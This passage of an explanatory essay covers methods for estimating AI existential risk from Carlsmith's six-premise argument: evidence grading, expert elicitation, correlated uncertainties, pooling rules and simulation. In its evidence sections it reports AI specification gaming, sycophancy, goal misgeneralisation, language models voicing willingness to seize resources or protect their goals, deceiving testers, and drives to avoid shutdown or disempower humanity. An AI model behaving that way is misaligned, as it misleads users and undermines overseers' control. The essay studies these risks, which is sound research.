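Several experts score each input on every criterion. The analyst averages or adds the scores and can divide the result by the maximum possible score to get a figure between 0 and 1. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also displayed the spread of the experts' scores to show their disagreement, and plotted each input's pedigree against its influence on the model's output.

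Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires American intelligence analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They must also explain the causes of uncertainty, such as the type, amount and age of the information and any gaps in it, but the directive provides no scoring method. By convention, "high confidence" implies good information from several sources, "moderate" implies plausible information with too little corroboration, and "low" implies fragmentary or doubtful information.

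Two raters can reach the same conclusion but give it different confidence labels. By 2023, the FBI and the US Department of Energy both thought that the COVID-19 pandemic had most likely begun with a laboratory incident, but the FBI had moderate confidence and the department had low confidence. They had different reasons, so the example doesn't show whether two raters would grade the same evidence alike. A reader who saw only the labels would not know that the reasons differed.

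The risk researcher Terje Aven and his colleagues attach a judgement about strength of knowledge to each probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for tests of AI systems, using criteria from a 2009 paper by Roger Flage and Aven. Raters judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the phenomenon well enough to predict it. Knowledge is strong if all the relevant conditions hold, weak if any one clearly fails, and moderate in between. Raters must still decide how much data counts as plenty.

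Wilson and colleagues stress that the rating does not measure the quality of the assessment. A careful assessor with scarce data will report weak knowledge, but may have done a better job than a careless one with a large dataset. This distinction applies to Carlsmith, who set out his reasoning for P3 to P5 in detail. P3 to P6 would all count as weak by Flage and Aven's criteria, whereas the pedigree matrix can separate P3 from P6.

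### Evidence for the six premises

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) provides a historical baseline for part of the chain. Hadshar examined published research and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Her review covers the topics of P3 and P4 and touches on part of P1. It does not assess the evidence for P2, P5 or P6.

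The evidence for P1 has changed most since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates software tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that the length of task at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This measures capability directly, but applying the result to everything in Carlsmith's definition of APS systems requires extrapolating beyond software tasks. The evidence for P2 is that companies already build and sell AI systems that plan and act for their users.

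Capability results should not raise the grades of later premises, because a system's skill at research has little bearing on whether its objectives are faulty. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and only proxies for a hazard.

On P3, Hadshar found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal it was given but not the intended one. An agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game went in circles, crashing repeatedly, because hitting targets earned more points than finishing. She found the evidence more speculative for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, researchers trained an agent on mazes where the reward was always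 in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner instead of to the reward.

Hadshar also cites 2022 experiments on language models, which are closer to the systems that companies deploy. Larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right. If specification gaming is the cause, these experiments directly measure a tendency that could lead to faulty objectives. But P3 is the stronger claim that systems without such objectives will be much harder to build than attractive systems that have them, which is a long extrapolation from sycophantic answers.

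For P4, Hadshar judged the theoretical case for power-seeking to be relatively strong, citing formal proofs that many objectives give a system reason to keep its options open. But she knew of no convincing example of power-seeking outside artificial test environments. Some language models had given answers that indicated a willingness to acquire resources or protect their goals. She notes that models may not act on the willingness they express, and that they may only have been reproducing similar text from their training data. Such answers are very weak evidence about the chance of a trillion dollars of damage.

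P5 has no comparable observations. The case for it consists of arguments about what highly capable systems could do and analogies such as the conquest of large societies by small forces with better technology. P6 is partly a value judgment about whether a future in which humans have permanently lost power could still be good. No experiment measures that, and some of the matrix's criteria hardly apply to P6.

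Like the ranges in the worked example, the scores in the next table are illustrative. They show how one assessor might apply the matrix to this evidence.

| Premise | Carlsmith's 2021 probability | Main kind of evidence | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Total (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 65% | Direct measurement, some extrapolation | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| P2 | 80% | Direct observation of what companies build and sell | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
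| P3 | 40% | Extrapolation from experiments | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| P4 | 65% | Argument, with extrapolation from tests | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| P5 | 40% | Argument and analogy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| P6 | 95% | Argument | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Components with the same probability can have different scores in the table. P1 and P4 are both at 65% but score 12 and 4, while P3 and P5 are both at 40% but score 6 and 2. P6 has the highest probability and the lowest score. A second assessor might well score any row a point or two differently, and Mustafa's results suggest collecting several independent sets of scores instead of asking a group to agree on one.

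A component can score high on evidence even when that evidence shows its estimate is wrong. The evidence on P1 is good, and by late 2026 it shows that Carlsmith's 65% is too low. Weight in Keynes's sense does not depend on which way the evidence points, so an annotation needs a few words on direction as well as a score. It also needs a date, because someone grading P1 in 2021 would have given it a lower score.

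### Combining grades along the chain

The chain rule combines the six probabilities into one, but no comparable rule combines the grades. The grades are ranks, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good, and multiplying them would be meaningless. An assessor who wants a single grade for the 5.1% usually takes the lowest grade or the average.

The weakest-link rule has a precedent in medicine. When a panel needs one grade for a whole decision, it typically uses the lowest grade among the outcomes it considers critical, according to CDC's *Overall Certainty of Evidence*, a handbook chapter for US vaccine advisers. Those outcomes are separate effects of a treatment, such as deaths prevented and serious side effects, rather than steps in a chain. In the worked example, the rule gives the whole estimate a 1 because P6 is graded 1.

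That grade gives little information about the 5.1%. If P6 varies across its whole illustrative range, from 0.90 to 1.00, and the other premises stay at their central values, the product changes only from 4.9% to 5.4%. Varying P5 across its range, from 0.10 to 0.70, changes the product from 1.3% to 9.0%. The premise with the weakest evidence is thus one of those that affect the product least. The rule would also hide progress, since the chain's grade would still be 1 if researchers found enough evidence to raise P5's grade from 2 to 12.

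That improvement would raise the average from 5.8 out of 16 to 7.5. But the average would rise by the same amount if P6 gained the ten points instead, although better evidence on P6 would probably change the estimate much less. The average also depends on how finely the assessor divides the argument. P1 combines the three properties that define APS systems. If the assessor made each property a separate step and gave each a 12, the average would rise from 5.8 to 7.4 with no new evidence. An assessor could therefore make the estimate look well supported by adding easy steps, much as adding doubtful steps can produce a low probability.

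The medical rule avoids the trouble with P6 because it counts only "critical" outcomes, so a badly evidenced outcome that would not affect the decision does not lower the overall grade. An assessor could likewise take the lowest grade among the components that noticeably move the product. In the worked example, that would be P5's score of 2. But an assessor cannot identify those components from the grades alone, which is why van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted pedigree against influence.

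P6 also needs a second look, because its score of 1 gives little support for the narrow range that makes it look unimportant. The assessor should either explain why the arguments for P6 rule out values below 0.90 or widen the range. If P6 were 0.50, the product would fall to 2.7%.

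## Eliciting a range for each component

For a real estimate, someone has to judge the ranges, and for P3 to P6 there is little to go on except opinion. Risk analysts have developed protocols for collecting expert opinion in a structured way, which is called expert elicitation. They designed these protocols mainly for quantities that will eventually be measured, such as the number of starfish on a reef, so a conditional probability in an AI risk chain is a harder case.

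### Writing the question

The analyst first has to define the event and its conditions precisely enough that two experts would picture the same thing. Carlsmith's premises are somewhat ambiguous. The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk), which turned his argument into an interactive model, discussed it with a group of research fellows, who pointed out that P3 could be true while some developers still had well-behaved systems that might help with defence. They also asked whether money spent on defence counts towards the trillion dollars of damage in P4, and noted that this premise fits badly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

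A question about P5 might therefore read: "Suppose that before 2070, AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended have caused more than $1 trillion of damage, not counting spending on defence. Some other AI systems may be working as intended. What is the probability that the power-seeking systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070?"

The format of the answer also affects the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the public's median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. This effect is most worrying for components with probabilities near 0 or 1. An expert who gives P6 a probability of 95% should also say whether a 1 in 20 chance that P6 is false sounds right.

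### Asking for four numbers

The IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") usually has each expert answer four questions in private. For P3 they would be:

1. What is the lowest plausible value for this probability?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the range you gave contains the right value?

Starting with the extremes makes people look for reasons on both sides before they settle on a number. Letting them choose their own confidence level also helps. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite earlier work showing that this reduces overconfidence, provided the analyst afterwards converts all the ranges to the same level. They do so by stretching or shrinking each side of the range in proportion:

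adjusted low = best − (best − low) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

The upper end works the same way. Suppose an expert gives both P3 and P5 a best estimate of 0.40 and a range of 0.10 to 0.70, but is 60% confident in the range for P3 and 80% confident in the one for P5. Without the fourth question, the two components would look equally uncertain. At a common level of 80%, the range for P5 stays the same and the range for P3 widens to 0.00 to 0.80.

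The adjustment is crude because it produces a zero even though this expert never suggested that P3 might be impossible. Experts should therefore see their adjusted ranges and correct any that they don't believe. The format also doesn't specify whether a "best estimate" is a mean, a median or the most likely value. These differ when a range is lopsided, so an analyst who plans to multiply the answers should tell experts which one to give.

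### Discussing and estimating again

The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them and give a second set of estimates in private. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and catch misreadings, and the experts don't have to agree.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 76 people and 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and later checked the answers against monitoring data. Of the 44 people who changed any best estimates in the second round, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the largest gains came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had put the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at 60 per survey tow and corrected it to 0.6 (the true figure was 0.14). The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

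Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would be accurate, and groups of five to nine did about as well as all 58 people who finished. An analyst with a limited budget can therefore recruit about ten people with varied backgrounds instead of searching for the best expert.

Discussion may help less with estimates of AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters worked in teams and could earn money by persuading one another, yet their estimates hardly converged.

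### IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method

A report by ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares five elicitation protocols on three points: whom the analyst questions, how much the experts interact and how their answers are combined. The protocols include IDEA and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). In SHELF, experts first make private judgements. A facilitator then helps them agree on one probability distribution, which should represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

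Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who perform better on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for these questions and for every quantity of interest. The analyst scores the experts on how well their percentiles match the true answers and on how narrow their ranges are. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight.

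| | IDEA | SHELF | Cooke's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert gives | Low, high, best estimate and confidence | A private distribution, often built from a median and quartiles | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
| Discussion | Between two private rounds | Led by a facilitator, until the group agrees | Limited |
| Final result | An average of the second-round answers | One distribution that the group accepts | A performance-weighted combination |
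| Main weakness for an AI risk chain | An average can hide a split in the group | Agreement can hide a split, and forceful speakers may sway it | Suitable calibration questions are hard to find |

Good evidence supports performance weights where calibration questions exist. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared them with equal weights in 49 studies, using calibration questions that had not been used to set the weights. Performance weights scored better in 42 of the studies. For Carlsmith's later premises, though, IDEA is more practical. The analyst should publish each expert's second-round range alongside the average.

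### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

Experts' 90% intervals usually contain the true value less often than the nine times in ten expected of well-calibrated experts. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, examined data from 21 experts who answered 16 calibration questions for a Japanese geological disposal programme. The two best experts' 90% intervals contained the true value for 14 and 12 of the questions (88% and 75%). In the reef study, one person's 90% intervals contained the true value for only five of 13 questions.

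Hemming and colleagues converted the reef participants' answers to 80% intervals, which contained the true value about 69% of the time. After discussion, the groups' averaged intervals contained it 77% of the time. Cooke and colleagues tested the 530 experts in their 49 studies for statistical accuracy at the 5% level. About three-quarters failed, whereas a well-calibrated expert should fail about one time in twenty.

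Results for any one expert are much less certain. Someone whose 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time has a 39% chance of capturing it on exactly nine of ten questions. Someone whose intervals contain it 70% of the time still has a 15% chance of capturing it on nine or ten. Dharmarathne and colleagues conclude that a proper test needs at least 50 questions, and preferably more than 80, whereas most elicitations can realistically include 10 to 30.

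A short test can still reveal severe overconfidence, and the analyst can then widen the expert's other ranges. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the true value 75% of the time, the analyst could treat a 90% range of 0.10 to 0.70 for P3 as a 75% range. Widening it to a 90% range gives 0.04 to 0.76. This assumes that the expert is as overconfident about P3 as about the calibration questions.

### Components with no answer to check

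All of those hit rates are for measurable quantities. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes eliciting these from eliciting probabilities, which nobody can look up afterwards. Even if P5's conditions came about and humanity lost power, we would not learn whether the right probability had been 10% or 70%. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, there was an 86.5% chance that at least one of P1 to P4 would turn out false, which would leave P5 untested. Dharmarathne and colleagues exclude probabilities from their study, noting that the bounds experts give for a probability do not correspond to percentiles.

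The fourth IDEA question needs rewording because "the right value" of P5 has no clear meaning. The analyst could ask for a range that the expert is 80% sure would contain their own probability after six more months of study. This question has an answer, at least in principle, and the analyst can roughly check it by asking again six months later.

Calibration questions can cover measurable quantities closely related to the component. For P3, an expert might predict how often next year's leading models will deceive their testers in a standard evaluation. For P4, they might predict the cost of the most damaging AI incident of the next two years.

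Analysts can also score people on many one-off events. If someone gives 70% to a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) used IDEA to forecast geopolitical events, and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used it to predict whether published findings would replicate. These tests check the best estimates but not the ranges around them.

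None of these substitutes is very close to P5. When the Forecasting Research Institute later checked its tournament's short-term questions, it found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy and how much long-term risk they had forecast. A good record is a reason to trust how someone handles uncertainty in general, but it may not help in choosing between 10% and 70% for a catastrophe decades away.

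### Disagreement between experts and doubt within one

Two panels can produce the same overall spread for P3 for opposite reasons. In one, three experts give 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, each with a standard deviation of only 0.05. In the other, all three give 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the analyst pools each panel's distributions with equal weight, the overall standard deviation is about 0.17 in both cases. This follows from a standard identity:

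total variance = average variance within experts + variance between their means

The divided panel needs to find out why its members disagree, while the united panel needs more evidence about P3. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges would hide the disagreement. If the divided experts gave ranges of 0.15 to 0.25, 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.55 to 0.65, the averaged range would be 0.35 to 0.45, which excludes two of the three best estimates.

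The MTAIR model measures disagreement between experts by fitting a distribution, for each premise, to the probabilities that Open Philanthropy collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's paper. The median of the reviewers' totals was about 9%, and the fitted distributions imply that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept the six premises as the right way to divide the question.

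Users can also enter their own best estimates and put the reviewers' spread around them. But this spread does not show how unsure any one person is. For example, the reviewers mostly agreed that P6 was close to 1, so the model gives it a narrow distribution even though the evidence about it is weak. They disagreed widely about P1, but plenty of evidence about it has since become available.

Estimates of the final risk can differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Very small estimates account for much of that ratio, and the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion has almost no effect on an average. The disagreement is still large without such small estimates. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand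 and near certainty.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. The other group expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Some people may worry less because they haven't encountered the arguments, while others may not have read them because they weren't worried. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied,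 so the percentages are limited evidence about AI experts in general.

Clusters like these affect several premises at once. Suppose half of a panel gives both P3 and P5 10%, the other half gives both 70%, and everyone accepts Carlsmith's other figures. The two halves then put the risk at 0.3% and 15.7%. The panel's average for each of the two premises is 40%, which gives Carlsmith's overall risk of 5.1%, though nobody on the panel believes that figure. These numbers are only an illustration, since Field did not ask about Carlsmith's premises. An analyst who finds such a split should report a separate chain for each group.

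### Agreement among sources that share information

Experts can also agree too closely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models in November 2026 for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken from a survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

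Kauk also asked each model for a 90% interval around its own estimate, which is distinct from the spread between models. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the intervals. The upper bound was on average 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one. Newer models agreed more closely with one another than older models did, yet their upper bounds were higher. Using agreement as a measure of certainty would therefore have suggested that uncertainty was falling, while the models' own intervals suggested the opposite.

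Agreement among the models is weak evidence that the risk is near 10%, because they learned from much of the same text. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo published polls. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

An error that all the sources share moves every answer in the same direction, so it doesn't add to the spread between them. The standard deviation between models was 4.6 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the typical error of each model would also be 4.6 points. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.9, the typical error would be about 14.5 points. The observed spread would be the same in both cases, so we can't determine the size of the errors from the spread alone.

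Correlation also limits what an analyst gains by adding sources. If *n* sources have errors of equal typical size, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.9, the 241 models would be worth about 1.1.

Human experts share information too. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied where the true values fell within each expert's distributions, across 40 panels with 698 experts, and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. With that correlation, by the formula, ten experts count as about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of experts counts as more than 2.6. Cooke also found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well the panel performed.

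An analyst who asks ten language models for a range on P3 should therefore treat the answers as little more than one opinion, and should not use the lowest and highest answers as the ends of the range. Ten experts from different backgrounds are a better source, but the analyst should still ask what each has read and whether any had seen Carlsmith's 40% before answering.

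## Multiplying uncertain components and summarising the result

Analysts usually combine the ranges for the six components by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies the six values and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting products form a distribution for the overall risk.

The simulation changes the headline figure only if the ranges aren't centred on the original estimates, the uncertainties about different components are related, or the analyst switches to a different kind of average. People often expect it to change the figure anyway, usually downwards.

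### Why the mean stays the same

Let X and Y be the uncertain values of two components, and write E[X] for the mean of X. If learning the value of X would tell us nothing about Y, the chance of any pair of values x and y is p(x) × q(y), so

E[XY] = Σ Σ x y p(x) q(y) = (Σ x p(x)) × (Σ y q(y)) = E[X] × E[Y].

The same argument then applies to XY and a third component, and so on along the chain. With continuous ranges, integrals replace the sums.

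Suppose P3 and P5 are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.70. The four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.49. Their average is 0.16, which equals the product of the two means, 0.40 × 0.40. Three of the four products are below that average because the single high value, 0.49, raises it.

The worked example treats every value within a component's range as equally likely (a uniform distribution). Carlsmith's figures are the midpoints of the ranges, so each component's mean is his original number and the mean of the product is still 5.1%. If the range for P3 ran from 0.10 to 0.90 instead, the headline estimate would rise to 6.4%, but only because the mean of P3 would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

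The mean is also the probability of the event. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5%. Someone who has to state a single probability for one event should therefore state the mean.

The result is not limited to single chains. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two paths to disaster:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability of transformative AI, p₂ is the probability of an AI takeover if transformative AI arrives, and p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of failing to make the AI well aligned and open to correction. No probability is multiplied by itself, so if the four uncertainties are independent, an analyst can get the mean of p(doom) by putting the four means into the formula.

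### The spread and the skew

Ranges do add information about the spread. For independent components with means μ and standard deviations σ,

variance of the product = (μ₁² + σ₁²) × … × (μₙ² + σₙ²) − (μ₁ × … × μₙ)².

In the worked example, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. The distribution has a long tail of high values. About 60% of the products are below the mean and 35% are below 3%. The middle 90% run from roughly 1% to 12%, and the most extreme combinations give 0.13% and 32%.

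Different summaries of a skewed distribution give different numbers. The median is the value that half the products fall below. The geometric mean of *n* values is the *n*th root of their product, and low values pull it down more than they do the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The table also includes a case in which P3 and P5 are always at the same point in their ranges.

| Summary of the product | All components independent | P3 and P5 move together |
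|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Median | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Geometric mean | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Standard deviation | 3.7 points | 5.0 points |

The geometric mean is the same in both columns because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the mean of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. An analyst who reports only the geometric mean will therefore miss the effect of the correlation on the risk.

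### Components that move together

When two uncertainties are related, the formula for the mean needs another term:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X tends to be high when Y is high. P3 and P5 could have a positive covariance if both depend on the same unknown, such as how hard it is to control what an AI system pursues. If the two always rise and fall together, their covariance equals the variance of either one, 0.03. The mean of P3 × P5 then rises from 0.16 to 0.19, and the overall mean rises from 5.1% to 6.1%. If they always moved in opposite directions, the overall mean would be 4.2%. If a single factor moved all six components together, it would be 8.6%, the highest mean that these uniform ranges allow.

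A simulation can include partial dependence. For example, it could use one random number to place both P3 and P5 within their ranges in half of the runs, and separate numbers in the other half. That gives a correlation of 0.5 and a mean of 5.6%.

This kind of dependence is easy to confuse with dependence between events, which the chain rule already allows for. When the assessor's uncertainties about the conditional probabilities are related, the probabilities themselves may need to change, as in the earlier example of fast and slow AI progress. Suppose P3 and P5 share one unknown probability, distributed uniformly between 0.10 and 0.70. If P3 is true, that probability was probably high, and the right figure for P5 becomes 0.19/0.40, or 47.5%. An assessor who imagined P3 coming true and then wrote 40% for P5 may already have made this adjustment, in which case adding the covariance would count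 it twice.

Safety measures can be much more likely to all fail if their failure rates are related. For example, four layers of protection might each have an unknown failure rate that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the four rates are independent, the chance that all four layers fail is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. If the layers share one unknown rate *r*, the chance is the average of *r*⁴, which is 1/5. Each layer on its own still has a 1/2 chance of failing. But each failure is evidence that the shared rate is high, so the chance that the next layer fails rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, and these four fractions multiply to 1/5.

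Failures can be linked even when their rates are known. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together. The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails independently of the others to one that fails less often but in the same circumstances as they do.

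If either of two routes is enough for disaster, positive covariance between their probabilities lowers the mean risk, which is E[X] + E[Y] − E[X]E[Y] − Cov(X, Y). Two routes with the ranges of P3 and P5 give a mean risk of 64% if their uncertainties are independent and 61% if they move together. Ignoring dependence can therefore overstate the risk.

### Choosing an average for several estimates

An analyst with estimates from several people also has to choose how to average them. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates logarithmic pooling with two forecasts over three outcomes, (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%). Logarithmic pooling gives (75%, 15%, 10%), while linear pooling gives (67.5%, 20.5%,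 12%). Logarithmic pooling puts the second outcome closer to the lower forecast because it gives more influence to an expert who considers something very unlikely. According to the paper, logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data.

The choice of average matters a good deal when probabilities are small. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%, when you don't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, which the essay argues is a bad answer. In a forum debate about pooling, one participant imagined two surveyors assessing a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, the other at one in ten trillion. Few people would sleep there, even though the geometric mean of the odds puts the chance of collapse at about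 one in three million.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, explain why neither average is right in general. The correct rule depends on how the estimates came about:

- If the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies, the arithmetic mean is correct, weighted by the probability of each case. For example, a claim about "Cambridge" might be 30% likely if it refers to the English city and 80% likely if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim is 55% likely.
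- If two well-calibrated people started from the same prior probability and then saw independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied, with a correction so that the prior counts only once. From a prior of 50%, two estimates of 80% combine to 94%.
- If both people saw the same evidence, the geometric mean of the odds is correct. It is also correct if they saw independent evidence from a prior of 50% and both exaggerated, reporting log-odds twice as large as their evidence justified.

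Multiplying the odds for estimates of 1% and 10% gives 0.1% if the shared prior was 50% and 2.1% if it was 5%. The same two estimates can therefore support anything from 0.1% to 5.5%, depending on where they came from. Tammet and colleagues also prove that, for any two estimates, averaging the probabilities, taking the geometric mean of the odds and multiplying the odds all give results on the same side of 50%. A test that scored only yes-or-no predictions at that threshold therefore could not distinguish the three rules. But decisions about AI risk may depend on thresholds of a few per cent, where the rules can disagree.

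The arithmetic mean is the right way to summarise one assessor's range for one component, because the values in the range are alternatives, of which at most one is correct. Pooling estimates from several experts is harder, because they are partly competing views of the world and partly noisy readings of shared evidence.

The result also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after multiplying. The two halves of the divided panel described earlier put the risk at 0.3% and 15.7%. Averaging their components and then multiplying gives 5.1%, while averaging the two totals gives 8.0% and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 2.4%. An analyst who wants the average of the panel's views should multiply each member's six numbers first and then average the products.

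### The Fermi-paradox method

The best-known attempt to simulate an AI risk chain used a method from astronomy. The Fermi paradox is that the huge number of stars seems to make alien civilisations likely, yet we see no sign of any. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life appears.

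In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the conflict comes from using a single number for each factor. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with a mean of 0.1. The product of the means is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

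"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" picks one published estimate at random for each factor in the Drake equation, multiplies the picks and repeats the process many times. The resulting number of civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 53 million but a median of 100, and in 30% of cases it was below one. With the paper's own ranges for the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the chance of a number below one was 52%.

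The result about means still holds. In the toy example, the average chance of intelligent life at a star is still one in a billion, and the expected number of inhabited stars is still 100. But the chance that all 100 billion stars are empty changes, because the stars share the same unknown factors, and if those factors make life very unlikely at one star, they make it very unlikely at all of them.

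AI risk concerns one world. If that world's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, its overall chance of catastrophe is 5%, the same as if the risk were known to be 5%. But for a hundred separate worlds with the same unknown risk, the chance that all of them survive is about 50%, compared with 0.6% if each were known to face a 5% risk. Sandberg and his co-authors studied a question closer to the hundred-world case, so their large correction does not carry over to AI risk.

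### Bates's survey

Bates applied the method to AI in *Dissolving AI Risk*, which he posted in 2022 under the name Froolow. He entered a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, which offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund had said that an estimate as low as 3% would be a major change.

Bates looked for published models that assign a probability to each step towards catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. To match the fund's question, he assumed that the relevant AI would be invented, and he separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. He then surveyed readers of three online forums interested in AI risk. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. He changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because odds are unusable at those extremes.

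Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying answers drawn at random from the survey, one per question. A simulation could therefore combine one respondent's figure for the difficulty of alignment with another's figure for containment. The geometric mean of the odds across the simulations was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

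Bates attributed the drop to low and high draws not cancelling out. After one very low probability, the product stays low even if the next probability is 100%. That is true of any single run, but the average across all runs is unchanged, as with the four products of 0.10 and 0.70.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on the survey predicted that the arithmetic mean of the simulations should match the product of the arithmetic means of the answers, which can be calculated without simulation. Bates calculated this product as 9.74%, compared with 9.65% in the simulations, and attributed the small gap to missing answers. So when he used the arithmetic mean throughout, simulating the uncertainty made almost no difference. The 18.7% and the 1.6% differ partly because he took the geometric mean of the odds before multiplying in one case and after multiplying in the other.

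Another commenter found a contradiction in the essay's figures. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so that probability can't be 1.6%.

A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in judging the contest, used a bet to argue against summarising with the geometric mean of odds. In the example, you need two coins to both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with each equally likely. Your chance of two heads is then either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose therefore gains $5 on average, so it is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would make the bet appear to lose about $11 on average.

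Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean. Both averages were snapshots of a distribution, he wrote, and the fund should put less emphasis on any single summary. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the distribution, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as an answer to the fund, which had asked for probabilities that its staff would be willing to bet at.

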